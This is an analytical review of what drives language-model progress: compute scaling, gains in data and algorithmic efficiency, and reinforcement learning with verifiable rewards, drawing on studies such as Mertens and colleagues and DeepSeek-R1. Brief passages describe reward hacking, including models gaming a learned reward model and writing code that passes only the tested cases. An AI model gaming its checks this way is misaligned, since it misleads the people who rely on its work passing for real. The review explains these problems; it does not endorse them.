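Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute much more to compute. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted a regression:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

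The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score after a correction for guessing. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods, and has one value for each of three periods, the first ending in September 2023 and the last beginning in July 2024. The developer effect captures what makes one company's models consistently better than others with the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

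These factors overlap, since some companies train larger models than others and later models tend to be larger. The credit each factor gets therefore depends on the order in which the factors are added to the regression. A Shapley decomposition averages the credit over every possible order. By this method, compute explained 32% of the variation among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Shared progress explained only 3% to 10%, depending on the sample, and developer effects explained 14% to 34%. Much of the remaining variation was specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times the compute of one at the 90th percentile to match it.

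The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, and split each model's score into the terms of the regression. Compute's share was 77% for the first and 88% for the second. These shares depend on the unit used to measure compute, because changing the unit shifts part of the score between the compute term and the constant. The breakdown of the difference between the two models' scores does not depend on the unit.

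| Source of the change, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| **Total (score rises from 30.2% to 84.6%)** | **+2.5** |

The parts do not sum exactly because of rounding. On these figures, more compute accounts for more than the entire improvement, and GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

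Away from the frontier, by contrast, developers have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. The first model to score 15% used 10^23.1 FLOP, and by the end of the period a major developer had reached that score with 10^21.4, a fiftyfold reduction. Including small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the fiftyfold reduction. Mertens and colleagues conclude that companies' secret methods mainly reduce the compute that small models need, while the developer with the most compute takes the lead.

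### Differences between models and change over time

The frontier result is weaker than it looks because the study overstates how fast compute at the frontier grew. It treats Llama 2 70B as the best model of its period, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. It also puts GPT-4.5's compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, an outside estimate about eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4. These two choices make compute at the frontier grow 5,000-fold in under two and a half years. At fivefold a year, it would have grown about 56-fold.

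The correction makes a large difference. The midpoints of the first and last periods are a little over 19 months apart, and compute that grows fivefold a year increases about 14-fold in that time. At the study's rate of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, this adds 0.9 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress. Compute then accounts for 56% of the combined gain, close to the half implied by the Llama models.

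Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, and compute remained the largest source of improvement. In this version, the best model in the last period was DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more compute added 1.5. But the appendix lists the total change as 2.5, while the two models' scores imply 1.8 and the listed parts add up to only 1.2. Any percentage based on this version is therefore doubtful.

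A more general difficulty is that what explains the differences between models may not explain why models improve. Suppose that every year some developers use a thousand times more compute than others, and that everyone's methods improve greatly from one year to the next. Compute could explain nearly all the differences within any year, even if better methods had caused all the progress between years. The Shapley figures have a similar problem. Among the 809 models, one at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times more than one at the 5th, so even a substantial improvement in everyone's methods explains only a small part of the variation between models.

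Companies with more compute also tend to have better data and more skilled staff, so the regression may attribute to compute some gains that came from those advantages. The developer effects remove any advantage that a company has in all its models, but not one that grows over time or that the company reserves for its largest models, for instance by assigning its best people to them. The average rate of 0.79 may also be too high for the frontier. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times more compute added only 0.47, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. At the lower rate, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, instead of 2.9.

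Controlled experiments are the best reply to the point about data and staff, because they show the effect of compute directly. In the scaling-law studies, the same researchers train every model on the same kind of data, and the loss still falls as compute rises. Marin, an open research project, demonstrated this effect in 2026 with a series of models called Delphi. It used small runs to forecast the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, and published the forecast before training the model. The training run used 300 times more compute than the runs behind the forecast, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. These experiments leave little doubt that more compute causes a lower loss, but they cannot show how much of the industry's progress came from compute, because they deliberately hold methods constant.

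Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence from change over time that compute drives progress, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Using thousands of open-weight models, they estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed after post-training, at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next. If methods were improving quickly, newer models should have scored above the old boundary, but they mostly did not on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The regression by Mertens and colleagues also supports the case for compute, since nearly all of its shared progress came between the first period and the second, and almost none between the second and the third.

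Computing power may also explain part of the gains from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to changes that help more as compute grows.

But the boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted did not hold for competition mathematics, where newer models kept beating older ones that had used the same pretraining compute. Raw pretrained models scored far below the boundary on this test but fairly close to it on MMLU-Pro, so much of the ability in mathematics appeared only after post-training. The study by Mertens and colleagues offers little evidence about this kind of progress, because it leaves out reasoning models, and its data do not record how much compute those models use while answering. Mathematics and programming also supply most of the evidence that progress sped up in 2024, so growth in pretraining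 compute explains the least about the areas in which models have improved fastest.

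## The case that better data and algorithms drive progress

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 was in 2020. It scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, so something other than the amount of compute must have improved. Anson Ho, who makes this comparison in a guide for Epoch AI, calculates that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell two- to fivefold a year. People who credit data and algorithms for recent progress think such gains matter at least as much as bigger budgets.

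### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. To estimate its growth, researchers choose a level and measure how much less compute later models needed to reach it. If one model reaches a certain score with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a model released a year later reaches it with 10²⁴, efficiency has tripled. Despite the name, anything that lowers the compute requirement counts, including better training data.

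The cleanest test would be to retrain large models with old methods, but that costs too much, so researchers mostly compare models that companies have already released. Some estimate the rate of progress by fitting a trend to models that reached the same level of performance with less and less compute. With few models, this estimate can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

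Others fit a formula to many models at once. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores in this one:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b covers everything else. The value used for k is 0.168, the average across the three Llama families, where only compute varies. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Gaining that much from compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168). By this estimate, efficiency has been growing slightly faster than training compute.

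The estimate is very sensitive to k. A k of 0.20, as in the Llama 2 models, gives a fourfold gain a year, while a k of 0.12, as in the Llama 3.1 models, gives about 20-fold. A smaller k raises the estimate for two reasons: it attributes more of the improvement to b, and it makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues put the range at a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

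### The main estimates

The most quoted figure comes from an earlier study led by Ho and published in 2024. Ho's team used hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. In 2025, Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also arrived at about threefold, but by tracking the price of running a model good enough to achieve a given benchmark score. They used open-weight models because any hosting company can offer them, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then removed the effect of cheaper chips, which left a 3.2-fold fall in price per year on GPQA. That figure covers only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. When they included all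 the open-weight models, the factor was 0.85, which means no measurable gain from better methods.

The three estimates fall between 2.8 and 4, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that they agree by coincidence, because they measure different things. The 2024 study is about training, and *The Price of Progress* is about running finished models. Amodei's figure also includes software that makes better use of the hardware, and Byrnes suspects that this leads to double counting. For example, a company's chips might run at 60% of their maximum speed, then drop to 40% when the company buys more, because they spend longer exchanging data. If engineers restore the 60%, Amodei may count a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who estimates compute from the number of chips has already counted that gain as extra compute.

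MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures by tracking the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a lower figure, a 7.5-fold gain shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it holds fixed |
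|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho | about 3x | 1.5x–64x | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3x | 1.5x–6.8x on GPQA | Benchmark score, measured by the price of running the model |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5x | | MMLU-Pro score |
| Amodei | about 4x | | A guess, including better use of hardware |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6x | 1x–50x | Capability score |
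| MIRI | 16x–60x | | Capability score, including post-training |

Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50, though he says his answer might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, but because the gains compound, that could mean anything from a 16-fold to a 1,300-fold gain after four years.

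Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and few benchmarks stay useful for long, so every estimate depends on limited data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a further problem with the 2024 study, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If developers with better methods tend to use less compute, small training runs will do surprisingly well. Compute will then look less useful than it is, and the study's formula will overestimate how quickly methods improved. If better methods go with larger runs, the formula will underestimate it. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his study found.

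Even with better data, researchers would still have to decide how to measure algorithmic progress. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho asks whether to count the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, or the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 performance. The two measures give the same result only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

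### How much of the gain comes from data

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as whatever is left after accounting for compute. Beren Millidge, a researcher who trains language models, thinks most of it is progress in data. His example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has almost the same architecture as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its training data. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3 also trained on much more text and therefore used more compute for its size.

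In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge explains why the choice of training text should matter so much. A model learns common patterns first and rarer ones later, as its size and the amount of data allow. In a raw copy of the web, the common patterns include forum slang, celebrity gossip and badly formatted pages, and a model has to learn many of these before it learns any serious mathematics. A much smaller model can learn mathematics if that is most of what it trains on. Millidge also argues that models, unlike people, don't have to learn easy material first. A mathematics textbook is often easier to predict than a stranger's blog, because the textbook follows rules and the blogger may write about anything.

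As a direct test, Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of text and one public training recipe, which specified the architecture, the optimizer and other settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained models on all 49 combinations at one compute budget and repeated parts of the experiment at others, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

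At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 (1.51 a year), and six years of improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year). Changing both together cut it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 a year). The gains overlap considerably, since they would multiply to a factor of 44 if they were independent.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Their models were tiny, trained with about a millionth of the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP model. Poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn the good parts. Strict filtering can even harm a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model must train on the same pages dozens of times.

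Their other caution is that much of the work on model design made large training runs possible at all. Millidge gives examples in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). A Transformer scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then applies an exponential function to the scores. In a large model, the scores can grow until the exponentials are too big for the computer's number format, and training becomes unstable. QK-norm prevents this by rescaling the numbers that produce the scores. It barely changes the loss of a small model, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows almost no benefit from it, although a far larger run might fail without it.

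The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a later collection than OpenWebText, did much worse in the experiment, probably because it contains a lot of computer code, patents and legal opinions, which are little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Programming tests might have ranked the two collections differently. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from using data that suits these ten tests, rather than data that is better in general. The experiment also left out text written by paid experts or by other models, on which companies now spend heavily, so it could equally have understated the contribution of data.

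### Innovations that help more as compute grows

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did no experiments with data, but it examined the algorithms much more closely. Its lead author, Hans Gundlach, also led *The Price of Progress*. The team changed one component of a small modern Transformer at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model represents word order, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the innovations tested saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so together they gave only a 7.9-fold improvement at this small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains, including the Transformer's own. The 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

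The team found most of the missing improvement in two scale-dependent innovations, changes of method whose benefit grows with training compute. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, to Transformers. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and must fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. During training, the correction signal fades as it travels back through every step. A Transformer can access any earlier token directly. In the experiments, it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of loss, but only a 29th to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to the compute of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

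The other was the switch from the scaling advice of Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla rule. The old advice was to enlarge models faster than their training data, which wasted more compute as budgets grew. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

All the other innovations, including mixture-of-experts models, add a factor of only about 2.6, which brings the total gain to 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the paper uses logarithms to compare their shares of the total. The two scale-dependent changes together give about 1,300-fold, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

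If this is right, it is hard to say how much progress came from better methods and how much from compute. Suppose a new method matches the old one with a tenth of the compute in small runs and a hundredth in runs 10,000 times larger. A company adopts it and spends the next few years enlarging its runs, without inventing anything else. Its efficiency advantage over the old method will grow from 10-fold to 100-fold, and observers may conclude that researchers kept finding improvements. The extra tenfold gain required both the method and the compute, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

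The choice of baseline can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers with two older designs. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and the Chinchilla paper appeared in March 2022, so both of the big innovations came before ChatGPT. On this account, inventions in model design since then explain fairly little of the recent progress. The efficiency gains since 2022 would come mostly from using older inventions at larger scale, from better data, and from post-training, which the study did not cover.

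The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation, however. The LSTMs had at most 20.5 million parameters, and the team extended their trend by about five orders of magnitude in compute. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. When the team assumed the two trends diverged 25% faster or slower than measured, the two big innovations still accounted for most of the gain. I have more confidence in the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than in any particular number for 2023.

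### Where the savings come from

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the network's layers with many smaller parallel networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A model with 400 billion parameters can therefore use only 13 billion for any one token. Training it takes about as many operations per token as training an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model, but it has much more room to store what it learns. This roughly halves the compute needed for the same performance, according to published estimates. The router and the traffic between chips add overhead, which may be why Gundlach and colleagues found that ordinary models still gave the best value at the lowest levels of accuracy.

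Filtering saves compute by removing text that would do little to improve the model. Developers remove duplicate pages and then often train a small model to predict which remaining pages will improve performance. If useful explanations rise from 2% of the text to 10%, the model trains on five times as many of them for the same compute. One project claims a tenfold gain in efficiency from its filtered web text, although most of the older collections it tested were within a factor of three of one another. Byrnes makes a rough check with nanochat, a project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He guesses that this 600-fold fall combines 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better software optimization and 8-fold better data.

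Filtering cannot supply what people seldom write down, such as the false starts on the way to a proof. AI companies pay experts to produce such material, and Surge AI, one of the firms that organize this work, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. AI companies also generate synthetic data, which is text written by models. A model can turn one rare technique into hundreds of different exercises with worked solutions, and a program can discard the solutions that fail a check. Millidge thinks this variety is important because a model needs less capacity to learn an idea that recurs in different forms than to memorize every example.

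In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ordinary text gives only one correct next token, but after "I really like", a teacher can show that "chocolate" is likely, "coffee" almost as likely and "gravel" very unlikely. The student therefore learns more from each example. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

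Counting only the student's compute would make this look like a gain of more than 30-fold, although compute had already gone into training the teacher. Synthetic data causes the same problem. Distillation mainly helps smaller models catch up with capabilities that a larger model already has, which fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that better methods matter most below the frontier. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the price of running models. It cannot explain every high estimate, since Ho and colleagues left out distilled models and still found gains of about sixfold a year.

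Better methods have sometimes improved the best models too. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, yet Ho and colleagues scored it 0.56 units higher, which is about as much as the best models usually gain in a year. OpenAI had trained a smaller model and put much more of its effort into post-training.

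## The case that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning drive progress

People who credit reinforcement learning for recent progress regard GPT-5, which had heavier post-training, as typical. They accept that pretraining supplies the knowledge, but think models became good at mathematics, programming and computer work by practising on tasks with checkable results and learning to reason at length before answering.

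### From human feedback to automatic checks

Companies already used reinforcement learning on the chatbots of 2022, mainly to make them helpful. OpenAI began with instruction tuning, in which people wrote good responses to sample requests and the pretrained model trained on them. Next, people compared pairs of the model's answers and picked the better one. OpenAI used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores should predict people's choices:

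chance that people prefer A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely, which produced a chatbot that answered in a way most people liked.

However, a reward model only estimates quality. After enough training against it, a model produces answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. The company used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. For reasoning tasks, it replaced the reward model with programs that checked the answers. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), can run for much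 longer.

### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek used the method in its simplest form for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. It took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual training on human examples. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, writing out its reasoning and then an answer.
2. A program compared each answer with the known one, or ran tests on the model's code. It checked that the reasoning was in the right place but ignored what it said.
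3. A formula compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question.
4. Training changed the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The formula gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and succeeds twice. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. The advantage is 0.75/0.43 = +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.25/0.43 = −0.58 for each wrong one.

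| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including any useless steps in a correct solution. Comparing correct attempts with failed ones corrects for this. Suppose a bad habit appears in one of the two correct attempts and five of the six wrong ones. The habit's total advantage is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58 ≈ −1.2, so training discourages it. A simpler method, which trains the model only to imitate its own successes, would copy the habit. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared the two methods and found that imitation improved the model faster at first but soon levelled off, with many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement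 learning kept improving it.

If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight. A model that succeeds half the time has a 99% chance of producing a group with both successes and failures. Questions of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that they gave the best average results in mathematics for the same number of attempts. But medium questions become easy as the model improves, so a company needs a steady supply of harder ones.

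### Why longer reasoning helps

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so if it has to answer immediately, it does little more for a hard problem than for an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps allows more computation, and the model can use the results of earlier steps because they are now part of its text. Researchers call the computation a model does while answering "test-time compute."

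Researchers knew before 2024 that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers. But a longer chain of reasoning has more places to go wrong. If each step is right 98% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of 100 steps is right only 13% of the time. Long reasoning helps when a model can find its mistakes and try something else.

RLVR can teach this without examples. If attempts that include a check of the work succeed more often, training makes checking more common. DeepSeek never told R1-Zero to reason for longer, but its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. At one point the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in training, both length and accuracy jumped. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports the same effect in a smaller NVIDIA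 model. Raising the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 lengthened the average response from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 55% to 62%.

Another way to use test-time compute is to generate many answers and choose among them, which works only as well as the selection method. OpenAI entered a specially trained version of its reasoning model o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when software selected its submissions and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, because the official tests then identified the best answers.

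### The evidence from o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, gave the first public evidence for the method. One graph showed accuracy on AIME rising smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and another showed the same for test-time compute. Although the curves have similar shapes, a reader's comment on *o1 a technical primer* notes that their scales are probably very different, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

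GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, solved about a tenth of the AIME problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. The gains were largest where answers are easiest to check. On graduate-level questions, the score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. When people compared answers to open-ended requests, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics and programming, but not for some language tasks.

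OpenAI did not say which pretrained model it had used. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes it to be GPT-4o. If so, nearly all the improvement came after pretraining.

DeepSeek's results are better evidence, because the company published both the starting point and the method. During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with majority voting. The training took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

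The amount of compute does not easily explain this improvement. R1-Zero's odds of solving a problem rose 19-fold. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, a pretrained model would need more than 5,000 times as much compute to improve that much. Extra compute may improve performance more in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro, and some of R1-Zero's early gain probably came from learning to present its answers properly. R1-Zero also uses far more compute per answer than it did at the start of reinforcement learning. Even so, 3.75% more pretraining seems unlikely to have had a similar effect.

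R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. To make R1, DeepSeek added training on example responses and preferences, along with more reinforcement learning on reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, compare the two models:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
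| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The additions greatly improved the model as an assistant but had little effect on its mathematics. Human feedback therefore explains much of why the public adopted chatbots in 2022, but probably not why models later became much better at mathematics.

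### How returns grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying what additional reinforcement learning buys. For a given model and set of problems, they found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on unseen problems of the same kind, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. B was about 2 for the best method tested. At that steepness, a run with twice C_mid achieves 80% of the possible gain, and a run with four times C_mid achieves 94%. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve closely predicted the second half.

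The ceiling on gains from reinforcement learning can be raised, so a nearby ceiling does not rule it out as a lasting source of progress. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but raised the final success rate. In one version of the method, calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller one used.

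Returns may also continue for longer than an S-curve predicts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to nearly twice the original budget. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. The two curves had been almost indistinguishable within the original budget, so short runs are poor evidence about where the gains will end.

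The leading companies have increased this training very quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Redwood Research attributes most of o3's improvement to this increase, since o3's pretrained model was probably not much better than o1's. This explanation overlaps with the one based on computing power, because RLVR gave companies a productive new use for compute and they went on to use much more of it.

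The timing of the 2024 speed-up also fits this explanation. Epoch AI could not separate reinforcement learning from longer reasoning as its cause, but separating them may not make sense for a model like R1-Zero, because the training made the longer reasoning useful.

### From mathematics problems to agents

Training a model on a mathematics problem requires only a question and a known answer. An agent takes many actions in a row, so training one requires an environment, which consists of a starting situation, some tools and a program that judges the outcome. A programming environment might, for example, contain a copy of a real project with a bug in it. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, and the output of each command is added to its text. At the end, hidden tests check the edited project. If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and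 each failing one gets −0.58, as before. Training changes only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, not those of the environment's replies.

A single check at the end can teach a model a long series of actions, although it provides little feedback. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on chess puzzles in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. The model made a move, the environment played the opponent's reply, and the model earned a reward only if every move in the solution was right.

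Checkers can cover more than mathematics and code. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training one model on five kinds of task. Code ran in an isolated sandbox and earned a reward equal to the share of tests it passed. Software generated 37,000 logic puzzles of 96 types, some of which, such as Rubik's cubes, had many valid solutions. Even an essay could have a checkable requirement, such as having exactly three paragraphs, though that check doesn't measure the essay's quality.

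R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues expected the next version to fix this, because an environment for tool use "is not hard to build". But in May 2025, Redwood Research believed that the number of useful environments limited reinforcement learning at AI companies, which were rapidly making more. Anthropic now has thousands. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes some newer systems that generate their own tasks and environments.

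In a reinforcement learning environment, a model learns only what the checker measures. It might pass the tests by writing code that works only for the tested cases, or fix the bug in a way that makes the project harder to maintain. This may be one reason software maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified.

### Does this training create ability or draw it out?

If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, pretraining deserves much of the credit for the results. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for this view. It measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with probability p of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once. If p is 1% and k is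 256, that chance is 92%, so pass@k can reveal abilities that a single attempt would nearly always miss.

Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was ahead of its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

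Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 if it strengthens one approach at the expense of others. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k, so the measure can detect new ability. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that more training, better exploration and interaction with an environment might change it.

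Reliability matters a lot even if they are right. A user with an unsolved problem usually can't tell which of 256 answers is correct. Reliability matters even more for agents, because their errors accumulate over many steps.

To test longer training, NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours, occasionally resetting the reference model that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. Average accuracy on the first attempt (pass@1) rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a model before and after this prolonged training, allowing many attempts at each problem. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the original model solved 0.1% within four attempts, while the trained model solved 88% on the first. On an easier set, the original model solved 10% with one attempt and 100% with 512,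 so the training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed there.

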